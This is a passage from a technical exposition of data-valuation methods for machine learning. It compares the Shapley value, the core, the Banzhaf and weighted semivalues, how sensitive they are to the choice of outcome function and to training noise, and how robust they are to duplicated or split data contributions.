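Linearity lets researchers compute an example's score for each test point, then add or average the scores as needed. Ghorbani and Zou argue that an example's overall value should be the sum of its values for the separate test points, because a model's loss on a test set is usually a sum over those points. Jia and colleagues point out that linearity also lets people calculate shares separately for each application that uses the same data.

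Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, are not convinced that linearity's convenience makes it a requirement of fairness. They point out that one can define v as accuracy on the whole test set from the start, and then there is nothing to add up.

Linearity also makes the rule divide each term of the polynomial without regard to the others. The term −z₁z₂z₃ corrects for the overlap between examples 1 and 2, but the rule still assigns a third of the correction to example 3, which duplicates nothing. Someone might prefer to give half the credit to each fact and then split the half for Russ's marriage between the two documents that state it, for shares of (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Any rule that does so breaks at least one of the axioms. A defender of the Shapley value could reply that example 3 deserves more than half because nothing else in the training set can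 replace it.

### The choice of outcome function

The axioms determine how to divide the effect for a given v, but not which v to use. Ghorbani and Zou think it is good that the scores depend on the task. They scored 22 UK health centers on the data each supplied for predicting three kinds of cancer. The Nottingham center's score for colon cancer was clearly negative, possibly because its healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly in age, the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the data as a whole.

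Large changes in the scores are harder to defend when two outcome functions describe the same task equally well. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) examine three choices that can change the scores without changing the final model.

The analyst must decide how to handle subsets too small to train on. Suppose a regression has 100 input variables and the subset contains only 80 records, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution. The analyst might reasonably switch to a different kind of regression or treat the model as untrained. As an extreme case, suppose the analyst defines v in the running example by treating every subset with fewer than three examples as untrained. Then only the full set produces the behavior, and the Shapley values change from (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), even though the model trained on all three examples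 is the same.

The scale of the score is another choice, and it can determine whether two examples are redundant. Mean squared error and its square root always agree on which of two models is better, but they measure improvements differently. Suppose the mean squared error is 9 without training, 4 with either of two examples and 1 with both. The first example added reduces the error by 5 and the second by 3, so the two are redundant. The square roots are 3, 2 and 1, so on that scale each example reduces the error by 1 whether or not the other is present, and the two don't interact.

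The last choice is how to weigh false alarms against missed cases when the true costs are uncertain.

Diehl and Wilson tested these choices on three classification tasks and two regression tasks. They varied the size below which a subset counted as untrained, up to a tenth of the dataset, compared squared error with its square root, and tried 100 cost ratios. They reported each Shapley value as a multiple of the average. On a credit dataset, changing only the rule for small subsets could shift the median example's value by about 5 times the average, and some values by as much as 15 times. The effect on a simple cleaning step was smaller. When they dropped the lowest-ranked 10 percent of examples, between 2 and 5 percent of all examples were kept under some choices of v and dropped under others.

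A biased analyst could exploit this by choosing the version of v that most favors a particular group of suppliers. The Shapley value combines averages for each subset size, so an analyst who has stored those averages can try many cutoffs for small subsets without training more models. Leave-one-out effects are less vulnerable to this because they use only the full set and the sets with one example missing, and taking the square root of the error does not change their ranking.

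Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, compared how training examples rank when a classifier is scored by accuracy and when it is scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the classifier flags. For each of eight datasets, they trained logistic regressions using 100 training and 50 test examples. They used the same random orders for both measures so that sampling noise would not account for the differences. The rank correlation between the two rankings runs from −1 if they are reversed to 1 if they are identical. For Shapley values, it was 0.95 on breast cancer data, −0.19 on data about Titanic passengers and −0.47 on credit data.

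The high correlation on the breast cancer data did not hold for every measure, either. When Tamine and colleagues replaced F1 with log-loss, which accounts for the classifier's confidence, the correlation with accuracy fell to −0.59. The datasets are small, and rankings might be more stable with more test examples, since a single prediction can change accuracy on 50 examples by 2 percentage points.

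The data used to measure the outcome can also affect the scores. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) kept the training data fixed and added random noise to the inputs of the validation set, the separate examples used to measure performance. They used a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a point according to the training examples closest to it and makes exact Shapley values quick to compute. With more noise, the scores moved closer to zero and fewer were positive, on both synthetic data and records of credit card customers.

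Shen and colleagues attribute this to changes in which training examples are nearest to each validation point. With a single validation point, noise shrank the scores sharply if the point was close to the boundary between two classes, and had much less effect on their spread if the point was far from it. But with two validation points, one from each class, the number of training examples with positive scores fell most when both points were far from the boundary. It fell by around 700 in that case, and by about 500 and 300 in the two cases with at least one point near the boundary.

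Part of the shift follows from efficiency. The average Shapley value is the total effect divided by n, so it must fall if noise makes the model perform worse on the validation set. The change in the scores' spread is more of a problem because it alters the relative payments. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that rescales the scores and restores the original share of positive ones. It brought the scores closer to the noise-free ones on the synthetic data and six real datasets. However, it takes its targets from scores on the clean validation set, so it is less useful to someone who has only the noisy version.

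When scores determine payments, the obvious precaution is to agree on v before anyone computes them. Diehl and Wilson suggest using consensus procedures or regulatory standards to do this. Analysts can also report how much the scores change under other reasonable choices of v. Tamine and colleagues note that many measures for two-class problems are approximately weighted sums of two basic quantities. Because the scores are linear in v, an analyst who has them for both quantities can calculate them for any weighted sum of the two without more training, and can easily see how far the weights must change before many examples change rank.

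Explaining one answer leaves less choice of outcome than measuring general performance, but still leaves some. The probability of the answer "Showing" and the logarithm of that probability would both be reasonable outcomes, and they could give the training examples different shares.

### The core

Yan and Procaccia propose dividing the total by a different principle, which is that no group should get less than it could achieve alone. With v(empty) set to 0, a list of scores x₁, …, xₙ is in the *core* if it satisfies

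Σ xᵢ = v(N), and Σ xᵢ over the members of S ≥ v(S) for every subset S

The core goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 work on markets. A division in the core gives every group of suppliers at least as much as it could earn by itself, so no group would do better by leaving to work on its own.

The Shapley values of the running example fail this test. Examples 1 and 3 can produce the behavior without example 2, but their scores add up to only 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6. For a division to be in the core, x₁ + x₃ must be at least 1. All three scores add up to 1, so x₂ can be at most 0. It also can't be negative, because the effect of example 2 alone is 0, so x₂ must be 0. The same argument for the subset {2, 3} makes x₁ equal to 0, which leaves (0, 0, 1) as the only division in the core.

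These are also the leave-one-out scores, partly because no example's score in the core can exceed its leave-one-out effect. The examples other than i must together get at least v(N without i), which leaves at most v(N) − v(N without i) for i. If the leave-one-out effects add up to less than the total, the core is empty, as it is for the five copies that each halve the chance of error.

The core is also empty for two copies that are each sufficient. Each would have to get at least 1, but there is only 1 to divide. The *least core* deals with such cases by relaxing every constraint by the same amount e, and making e as small as possible:

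Σ xᵢ over the members of S + e ≥ v(S)

For the two copies, this requires x₁ + e ≥ 1 and x₂ + e ≥ 1. Adding these gives 1 + 2e ≥ 2, so e must be at least 1/2. At e = 1/2, the only solution is (1/2, 1/2). These scores match the Shapley values, but only if each constraint is relaxed by half of the total effect.

| Case | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two examples suffices | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | empty; least core 1/2, 1/2 |
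| Two examples, both necessary | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | any split of 1 without negative scores |
| Running example | 0, 0, 1 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 0, 0, 1 |

When no second difference is negative, so that examples never make one another less useful, the Shapley value is always in the core. In any order, each member of a group S joins after the earlier members of S, and any other examples already present can't reduce what it adds. The members' credits therefore add up to at least v(S) in every order, and so do their average credits. The Shapley value need not be the core division with the smallest sum of squares, although Yan and Procaccia say that it is in this case. If v = z₁ + z₁z₂, the Shapley values are (3/2, 1/2), while the core division with the smallest sum of squares is (1, 1). Yan and Procaccia don't expect the condition on second differences to be typical of machine learning, where extra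 data usually brings diminishing returns.

The least core often contains many divisions, so choosing one requires a tie-breaking rule. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) shows how much the chosen division depends on that rule. In its example, four useful players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14, and earn a bonus of 60 if all four are present. Two "distractors" add 5 each, but the presence of either one cancels the bonus. The four useful players therefore achieve 100 by themselves, while all six achieve 50.

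If the players were training examples, the distractors would be two documents with redundant harmful effects. Removing only one of them lowers the outcome by 5, because the other still blocks the bonus, so each has a leave-one-out effect of +5. Each also has a Shapley value of +3, because a distractor adds 5 in every order and destroys the bonus in only one order out of 30. The least core has to give the useful group much more, and assigns the two distractors a total of −20. But a standard solver gave one distractor +5 and the other −25, although they are identical. Choosing the division with the smallest sum of squares gave each distractor −10, but gave all four useful players the same score of 17.5. The nucleolus, a refinement that minimizes the largest shortfall, then the second largest and so on, also gave each distractor −10 and kept the useful players in the right order.

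When ties are broken by choosing the scores with the smallest sum of squares, the least core satisfies efficiency, symmetry and null player, but not linearity. Yan and Procaccia consider stability a better requirement when the scores are prices, and cite experiments in which the core predicted better than the Shapley value how people divided money in markets. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) likewise interprets core scores as the prices a buyer must pay to keep the data available.

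The strength of this argument depends on whether a group could really leave and obtain v(S). A few hundred patients are unlikely to train and sell a medical model of their own, and v(S) would measure that model's accuracy, not the income from it. In the core, competition also drives the prices of examples 1 and 2 to zero, because their suppliers can replace each other, even though the model needs one of the two documents. Those prices may be a good forecast of what a buyer would pay, but they don't adequately explain which documents produced the answer.

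Researchers have compared the rules by deleting the highest-scoring data and retraining, but the results have not settled which is better. Yan and Procaccia found that the least core identified important examples better than Shapley estimates on synthetic data, and slightly better on photographs of dogs and fish. Kera and colleagues repeated the comparison with a method that approximates the nucleolus. On the synthetic data, deleting the examples this method ranked highest reduced average accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points more than deleting those with the highest Shapley estimates. On the photographs, the extra reduction was only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

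Both studies limited each method to at most 50,000 evaluations of v. In Yan and Procaccia's synthetic test, a standard Shapley estimate needed about 2.17 million to converge. The results may therefore reflect which scores are easier to estimate within that limit more than which division is better. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* reported the opposite in one experiment with 1,000 training points, where the Shapley value identified the more critical data. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, repeated Yan and Procaccia's experiments and concluded that the estimated least core is so sensitive to the details of the learning problem that it is difficult to apply.

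## The Banzhaf value and other weighted averages

The least core satisfies efficiency but not linearity. The semivalues are a family of linear rules that includes the leave-one-out effect and the Shapley value. They need not satisfy efficiency, so their scores may not add up to the total effect.

### What remains without efficiency

Without efficiency, the other three axioms leave the scale of the scores open. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981), in *Value theory without efficiency*, keep linearity and symmetry and add two conditions:

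- **Projection:** if no examples interact, each example's score is the amount that it adds.
- **Monotonicity:** if extra data never lowers the outcome, no example has a negative score.

Together, the four conditions imply the null-player axiom. For a training set of fixed size, every rule that meets them has the form

φᵢ = Σ p(|S|) [v(S, i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i. The weights p(|S|) are never negative, depend only on the size of S, and add up to 1 over all these subsets. Any weights of this kind also satisfy the conditions, so the only choice left is how much weight to give each subset size. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest subset, and the Shapley value gives each size a total weight of 1/n.

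The theorem also covers training sets of different sizes, whose weights must be consistent with each other. Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, state this as a separate axiom: adding an example that never changes the outcome must not change the other scores. Some weights that look reasonable violate this axiom. With three examples, one could count only the marginal contributions to subsets of exactly one other example, which gives scores of (1/2, 1/2, 1) in the running example. If an irrelevant fourth document is added, each old subset S becomes two subsets, S alone and S with the new document, and their weights must add up to the old weight of S. The empty set had no weight, so subsets of size 0 and 1 can have none. The pair had no weight either, so subsets of size 2 and 3 can have none. Every weight would then be zero, which contradicts the weight originally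 given to the one-example subsets.

Papers on data valuation often call any rule of the weighted form a "semivalue", whether or not its weights extend to larger training sets. This looser usage seldom matters in practice, because nearly all the rules that researchers use have weights that do extend.

### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight. With n examples, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets of the others, so

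Bᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S, i) − v(S)]

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power, where it measures how often a voter would decide the outcome if every combination of the other voters' votes were equally likely. According to *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022), Lionel Penrose introduced it in 1946, and John Banzhaf and James Coleman each reinvented it later.

In the running example, example 1 can join four subsets: the empty set, {2}, {3} and {2, 3}. It changes the outcome only when it joins {3}, so it scores 1/4. Its copy, example 2, also scores 1/4. Example 3 changes the outcome when it joins {1}, {2} or {1, 2}, but not the empty set, so it scores 3/4. The three scores add up to 5/4, although the total effect is 1.

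Weighting all subsets equally gives medium-sized subsets more total weight than small or large ones, because there are far more of them. With 1,000 other examples, over 99 percent of the subsets have between 450 and 550 members. For a large dataset, the Banzhaf value therefore measures what an example adds to a random half of the data.

The Banzhaf value lacks efficiency, but when two players merge and act as one, it gives the merged player the sum of their separate scores. In 1988, the game theorist Ehud Lehrer characterized the Banzhaf value using a condition on such mergers in place of the efficiency condition used for the Shapley value.

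To see why the property holds, take any subset S that contains neither i nor j. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to what i adds when j is absent and when j is present, and likewise for j. Adding the four halves gives

½[v(S, i) − v(S)] + ½[v(S, i, j) − v(S, j)] + ½[v(S, j) − v(S)] + ½[v(S, i, j) − v(S, i)] = v(S, i, j) − v(S)

The right-hand side is what the merged player adds to S. In the running example, merging the two copies leaves two documents, both necessary. The merged document has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, which equals the sum of the copies' separate values of 1/4 each. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the copies' separate Shapley values add up to only 1/3.

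The sum is exact for every pair of examples, but not for groups of three. Merging the copies also lowers the Banzhaf value of example 3 from 3/4 to 1/2, so a second merger starts from different scores. The scores of all three examples can therefore add up to 5/4.

### One curve for all the rules

Drawing one curve for each example makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose each of the other examples is independently included in the training set with probability t. The marginal-contribution curve gᵢ(t) is the expected change in the outcome from adding example i. At t = 0, example i is added to an empty training set, and at t = 1, it is added to a set containing all the others.

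The curve follows from the polynomial form of v. In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed letting the variables zᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, with zᵢ as the probability that example i is included. No variable appears in the polynomial with a power above 1, as Heidari and colleagues also note, so putting in the probabilities gives the expected outcome. This extended function is called the multilinear extension. Its slope in the direction of zᵢ, with every other variable set to t, is the curve:

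gᵢ(t) = Σ c(A) t^(|A| − 1), over all sets A that contain i

Each term counts only if the other |A| − 1 members of A are present, which has probability t^(|A| − 1).

At t = 1 every power of t is 1, so gᵢ(1) is the sum of the coefficients, which is the leave-one-out effect. At t = 1/2 every subset of the other examples is equally likely, so gᵢ(1/2) is the Banzhaf value. The area under gᵢ from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value, because the area under t^(|A| − 1) is 1/|A|, and the Shapley value gives each member of A the share c(A)/|A|. The same result follows from letting each example arrive at a random moment between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, and when example i arrives at time t, each of the others has already arrived with probability t.

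In the running example, v = z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − z₁z₂z₃, so the curves are

g₁(t) = g₂(t) = t − t²

g₃(t) = 2t − t²

The curve for the copies starts at 0, because a copy is useless without example 3. It peaks at 1/4 when t = 1/2 and returns to 0 at t = 1, where the other copy is certain to be present. The curve for example 3 rises from 0 to 1.

The slope of an example's curve is the sum of its expected second differences with each of the other examples, so the curve falls where redundancy with those examples outweighs complementarity and rises where the reverse holds. The table gives the curves for the running example and some simpler cases.

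| Case | Curve for one example | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two examples suffices | 1 − t | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two examples, both necessary | t | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ten examples, all necessary | t⁹ | 1 | 1/512 | 1/10 |
| Five copies that each halve the chance of error | ½(1 − t/2)⁴ | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Running example, either copy | t − t² | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
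| Running example, example 3 | 2t − t² | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |

Without efficiency, the scores can add up to much less than the total effect, as they do in the case of ten necessary examples. For any one of the ten, a random half of the data contains the other nine only once in 512 times, so each Banzhaf value is 1/512. The ten values add up to about 0.02, although the examples together produce the whole effect of 1. Someone who used these scores to explain an answer that required all ten examples might conclude that none of them mattered.

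The full theorem of Dubey and colleagues is that every semivalue is an average height of this curve, weighted by a probability distribution over t, and that different distributions give different semivalues. A proof in the 1979 version, Dubey, Neyman and Weber's *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, shows where the distribution comes from. The weights describe a random choice of which other examples are present, and by symmetry, relabeling the examples doesn't change the probabilities. Because the weights for different training-set sizes are consistent with each other, this random choice extends to an endless sequence of examples. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, any such sequence behaves as though someone first drew t at random and then included each example with probability t.

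This limits the scores a semivalue can give. In the running example, a copy cannot score more than 1/4, the highest point of its curve. It reaches 1/4 only if all the weight is at t = 1/2, where example 3 scores 3/4. So no semivalue can produce the shares (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), which would give each fact half the credit.

### Choosing where to put the weight

A *weighted Banzhaf value* puts all the weight at one point, w, so the score is gᵢ(w). Setting w to 0.5 gives the ordinary Banzhaf value, 1 gives leave-one-out, and 0 gives the effect of each example by itself. With w = 0.8, the scores in the running example are (0.16, 0.16, 0.96). Li and Yu point out that every semivalue is a mixture of weighted Banzhaf values. The Shapley value is the mixture that weights all values of w equally.

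*Beta Shapley*, which Kwon and Zou (2021) introduced in *Beta Shapley*, spreads the weight along the curve instead. Its two parameters, α and β, set the weight at t in proportion to

t^(β − 1) (1 − t)^(α − 1)

With α = β = 1, the weight is uniform and the rule is the Shapley value. Raising α shifts the weight toward small subsets, and raising β shifts it toward large ones, which moves the scores toward the leave-one-out effects.

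| Rule | Weight on t | Examples 1 and 2 | Example 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | mostly near 0 | 2/15 each | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| Shapley value | uniform | 1/6 each | 2/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | all at 1/2 | 1/4 each | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| Beta Shapley (1, 4) | mostly near 1 | 2/15 each | 14/15 | 6/5 |
| Leave-one-out | all at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two versions of Beta Shapley give the copies the same score for different reasons. Example 3 is usually missing from small subsets, and the other copy is usually present in large ones.

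Kwon and Zou argue for giving more weight to small subsets because an example's effect becomes too small to measure in large ones. If v is the log-likelihood, the change from adding one example shrinks roughly with the square of the subset's size. In simulations with 500 examples, as the subsets grew, the average marginal contribution generally became smaller relative to the random variation caused by which other data were in the sample.

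They also tested the argument on mislabeled data by changing the labels of a random 10 percent of examples in each of several 200-example datasets. In small subsets, adding a correctly labeled example helped accuracy clearly more than adding a mislabeled one. In subsets of more than about 150, the two groups were hard to tell apart. The Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight, so the large subsets add noise to the scores without adding much information.

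Giving more weight to small subsets suits outcomes such as overall accuracy, where each extra example usually matters less than the one before. It doesn't suit a behavior that needs several facts at once, because the effect then appears only in large subsets. When ten examples are all necessary, Beta Shapley with α = 4 and β = 1 gives each one about 0.0014, compared with a Shapley value of 0.1. The axioms don't determine which subset sizes should get the most weight, because that depends on the outcome function.

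### Noise between training runs

Vary and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, noise between training runs can outweigh the effect of changing the data. Wang and Jia ask which semivalue's ranking of training examples changes least when the measured outcomes are noisy.

They answer with the *safety margin*. Suppose that, for two examples i and j, v(S, i) exceeds v(S, j) by at least τ on average over the subsets S of each size that contain neither example. Every semivalue then ranks i above j. A semivalue's safety margin is the size of the smallest disturbance to v that could undo this ranking, in the worst case over all pairs of examples and all outcome functions that meet the condition. The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared changes over all subsets.

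The difference between two semivalue scores has a simple form, because the terms v(S) and v(S, i, j) cancel:

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ a(S) [v(S, i) − v(S, j)]

Here a(S) = p(|S|) + p(|S| + 1). The cheapest way to reverse the ranking is to concentrate the changes on the subsets where a(S) is largest. The safety margin is therefore proportional to

τ Σ a(S) / √(Σ a(S)²)

For a given sum of the weights a(S), the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. With equal weights, a small change at one subset has no more effect than the same change at any other, so the Banzhaf value has the largest possible margin.

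Leave-one-out is at the other extreme, since its ranking of i and j depends on only two outcomes, v(N without i) and v(N without j). With ten examples, the Shapley value's margin is about 5.8 times that of leave-one-out, and the Banzhaf value's is 16 times. With 20 examples, the figures are about 13 and 512. With three, as in the running example, the Shapley and Banzhaf values have the same margin, because the Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so a(S) is 1/2 for every S.

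Wang and Jia measured how much training noise changes the scores of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of which had wrong labels. For each sampled subset, they trained a small neural network five times with different random seeds, which gave five versions of every score. The average rank correlation between versions was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. With leave-one-out or Shapley scores, fewer than 10 percent of the images ranked as most or least valuable stayed in that group in all five versions.

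These figures partly reflect how Wang and Jia estimated the scores. They allowed each rule 50,000 subsets. The Shapley method adds images one at a time in a random order, so 50,000 subsets cover only about 25 orders of 2,000 images, and each score averages about 25 noisy marginal contributions. Leave-one-out also had about 25 runs for each training set. The Banzhaf method uses all 50,000 results in every image's score, which averages out much more of the noise. The five versions also shared the same subsets, so if these were unrepresentative, all five would contain the same error and still agree with one another.

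Estimation doesn't fully explain the Banzhaf ranking's stability. Wang and Jia also computed exact scores for ten synthetic examples and added random noise of equal size to every outcome. The Banzhaf ranking was again the most stable.

The guarantee assumes the worst possible disturbance, but training noise isn't chosen to do the most damage, which Wang and Jia list as a limitation. The guarantee also requires i to do better than j at every subset size, which rules out many pairs with strong interactions. For instance, it doesn't cover examples 1 and 3 in the running example, which tie on the empty set because neither has any effect by itself.

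With more realistic noise, a different rule may be more stable. Li and Yu model the noise in v(S) as a product of independent random factors, one for each example, whose distribution depends on whether the example is in S. Let a be the variance of a factor when its example is absent, b the variance when it is present, and c the covariance between the two. If c is smaller than both a and b, the most stable semivalue, in the sense of having the least uncertain scores in the worst case, is a weighted Banzhaf value with

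w = (a − c) / (a + b − 2c)

When a = b, this gives w = 1/2, the ordinary Banzhaf value. If including examples makes the outcome noisier, b is larger than a, and the best w favors smaller subsets. Li and Yu describe the noise model as idealized, but when they fitted it to two real datasets cut down to ten training examples, the w it predicted (0.53 in both cases) gave the most consistent scores.

They then compared the rules on 20 larger datasets, training with ten random seeds on each. The most stable weighted Banzhaf value had w = 0.5 on only one dataset. On the others, the best w ranged from 0 to 0.85. Since they picked the best w from 21 candidates after seeing the results, some of its advantage may be luck. The ordinary Banzhaf value was much more stable than the Shapley value on all 20 datasets, with average rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.97, compared with 0.00 to 0.33 for the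 Shapley value. As in Wang and Jia's experiment, the estimation methods differed between rules, which probably widened the gap.

The Banzhaf value also tends to be less sensitive than the Shapley value to the choice of performance measure. When Tamine and colleagues replaced accuracy with F1, the Banzhaf ranking changed less than the Shapley ranking on seven of eight datasets. On the Titanic data, the accuracy and F1 rankings had little in common under the Shapley value but had a correlation of 0.94 under the Banzhaf value.

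A stable ranking can still be a bad one, as alphabetical order would be. When Wang and Jia used the scores to find wrong labels in 13 datasets, the Banzhaf value did best on six, but on a dataset of fraudulent transactions its F1 score was 0.47, compared with 0.65 for the Shapley value. In Li and Yu's tests of finding wrong labels, the weighted Banzhaf value did best with w = 0.05 on 13 of the 20 datasets, which supports Kwon and Zou's case for small subsets. On one synthetic dataset, w = 0.8 gave the most stable ranking, but w = 0.05 was best for finding wrong labels.

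Stable scores can still be wrong about the effect of removing an example. The Banzhaf value of example 1 would be 1/4 in every run, yet deleting example 1 from the full training set changes nothing. This is because the score is an average over random halves of the data, which is also why Wang and Jia can equate it with the coefficient from a linear regression on random subsets. Training on the highest-scoring examples can also work poorly because, as *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* points out, they may be duplicates or all belong to one class.

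## Copies, split contributors and merged contributors

Duplicates are a hard test of these rules, because copying data costs almost nothing and the rules disagree sharply about what a copy deserves. Suppose the training set contains k identical documents, any one of which is enough for a behavior. The behavior is missing only when all k documents are missing:

v = 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) ⋯ (1 − zₖ)

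Adding one of the documents changes the outcome only if the other k − 1 are absent, so each has the marginal-contribution curve

g(t) = (1 − t)^(k − 1)

With k copies, where k is at least 2, the curve falls to 0 at t = 1, so every leave-one-out effect is 0. The area under the curve is 1/k, which is the Shapley value of each copy. The height at t = 1/2 is 1/2^(k − 1), which is the Banzhaf value of each copy. For ten copies, the Shapley values are 0.1 each and add up to the whole effect, while the Banzhaf values are about 0.002 each and add up to about 0.02.

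Ten documents that are all necessary have the same Shapley and Banzhaf values, because t⁹ is the mirror image of (1 − t)⁹ about t = 1/2. Of the three rules, only leave-one-out gives different values in the two cases.

### Providers who copy their own data

Suppose two providers hold the same document, and the first submits m copies of it while the second submits one. The first provider's total is then m/(m + 1) under the Shapley value and m/2ᵐ under the Banzhaf value.

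| Copies from the first provider | Shapley totals (first, second) | Banzhaf totals (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/8, 1/8 |

Under the Shapley value, the first provider gains with every extra copy. Under the Banzhaf value, the first extra copy leaves its total unchanged and the second lowers it. The other provider's total falls faster, so if a data market rescaled the Banzhaf scores to pay out a fixed budget, the first provider would again receive 2/3 and then 3/4 of it. Any rule that scores identical documents equally and divides up the whole effect must give these shares.

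The same reasoning applies to a document that only helps alongside other data. Let g(t) be its curve before anyone copies it, and suppose that a copy adds nothing once another copy is present. With m copies, each contributes only when the other m − 1 are absent, so their combined curve is

m (1 − t)^(m − 1) g(t)

At t = 1/2, the factor in front of g(t) is 1 for one copy, 1 for two, 3/4 for three and 1/2 for four. Copying therefore never raises the provider's Banzhaf total as long as the document's original score is not negative. For the Shapley value, the factor weights the values of g(t). These weights always average 1 but shift toward t = 0 as m grows, so the provider's total approaches g(0), the effect of the document by itself.

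Copying therefore raises a supplier's total Shapley value when a document is worth more by itself than alongside other data. In the running example, copying lowers the total because the document is useless without example 3. With only examples 1 and 3 in the training set, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the supplier of example 1 adds example 2, the supplier's total falls to 1/3, and a third copy would lower it to 1/4.

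Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, rule out such cases by assuming diminishing returns, meaning no second difference is positive. They call a rule *replication robust* if a provider can never raise its total by submitting more copies. They write the provider's total as a weighted sum of its average marginal contributions to subsets of the other providers' data, with one weight for each subset size. A rule is replication robust if and only if copying never increases the combined weight on subsets up to any given size.

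The condition makes sense because, with diminishing returns, a provider contributes most to the smallest subsets. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a provider adds 3 on average to the empty set, 2 to one other provider's data and 1 to the data of both others. The Shapley weights are 1/3 each, which gives a weighted total of 2. After the provider copies its data once, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the total rises to 7/3. The Banzhaf weights stay at 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the total stays at 2.

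Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value meet the condition. A weighted Banzhaf value meets it only if w is at least 1/2, because two copies multiply the provider's total by 2(1 − w). A rule that is good for cleaning data can therefore be a poor way to set payments. In Li and Yu's search for wrong labels, w = 0.05 most often did best, but at that setting 20 copies would multiply a provider's total by about 7.5.

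Han and colleagues tested the theory on one land-cover and two image datasets by having one seller resubmit its data under more and more identities. The seller's share of all payments rose under the Shapley value in every setting, but not under the Banzhaf value. Rescaling removed the protection in the two-provider example but not in these tests, probably because the other sellers' data did not duplicate the copied data. A provider gains little by slightly altering the copies to avoid detection. If an altered copy adds at most ε when another copy is present, the alterations raise the provider's total by at most ε per copy.

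Replication robustness doesn't cover people who copy someone else's data. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that the Banzhaf value is vulnerable to "pure infringers", who contribute nothing original. If an infringer adds example 2, a copy of example 1, to a training set of examples 1 and 3, the Banzhaf value for example 1's author drops from 1/2 to 1/4, and the infringer gets 1/4. Under leave-one-out, the infringer gets nothing, but the author's score falls from 1 to 0, so a competitor could copy a document just to eliminate its author's payment.

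### Doubled data and added noise

In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) illustrate these differences on a small two-dimensional dataset. Their classifier labels a point by a vote among the five nearest training points. Only three training points in the original dataset had a nonzero leave-one-out value. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the dataset by copying every point, all the leave-one-out values became 0, while most of the nonzero Shapley and Banzhaf values stayed nonzero.

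Duplicating every point would do this to almost any dataset when there are two classes and the five nearest points vote. Those five are then two pairs of copies and one member of a third pair. Removing any one of the five brings the other member of the third pair into the vote, which never changes the majority.

Zhang and colleagues also added a cluster of points with random labels in a corner of the original dataset. These points had Banzhaf values of 0 and left the Banzhaf values of the original points unchanged. But the total Shapley value of the original points fell by over 25 percent, because some of the value was assigned to the random points.

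The cause is the weight the Shapley value gives to very small subsets. Suppose 100 training points are closer to the test point than a noise point is. The noise point gets a vote only if at most four of those 100 are present. Under the Shapley weights, the number present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so the noise point gets a vote with probability 5/101. In a random half of the data, the probability is less than 10⁻²³.

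The Banzhaf value has this protection because the noise is far from the test point. Random labels close to a test point could change the vote in many large subsets, and so change the other points' scores. The Banzhaf value also gives near-zero scores to the neighbors of a test point deep inside its own class. Zhang and colleagues see this as a useful sign that the test point needs no more data. But as an explanation of why the classifier gets the test point right, these scores have the same weakness as the tiny scores for ten copies.

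### Splitting and merging

A provider can also register one contribution under several names without copying anything. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) starts with two providers whose data are both necessary, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the first provider divides its data between two accounts and all three parts are necessary, each part gets 1/3 and the first provider's total rises to 2/3. With k accounts, its total is k/(k + 1) under the Shapley value and k/2ᵏ under the Banzhaf value, the same as for extra copies.

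Splitting can increase a provider's credit by a larger factor when there are more providers. If n providers are all necessary and one splits into k accounts, its Shapley total grows by a factor of nk/(n + k − 1), which approaches k as n grows. For two accounts the factor is 2n/(n + 1), and *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) proves that no voter can gain by a larger factor by dividing its votes between two identities. Charging for each account reduces the gain from splitting. With two providers and a total effect of 1, a second account adds 1/6 to the splitter's total and a third adds 1/12, so a fee of 0.1 per extra account would make the third unprofitable.

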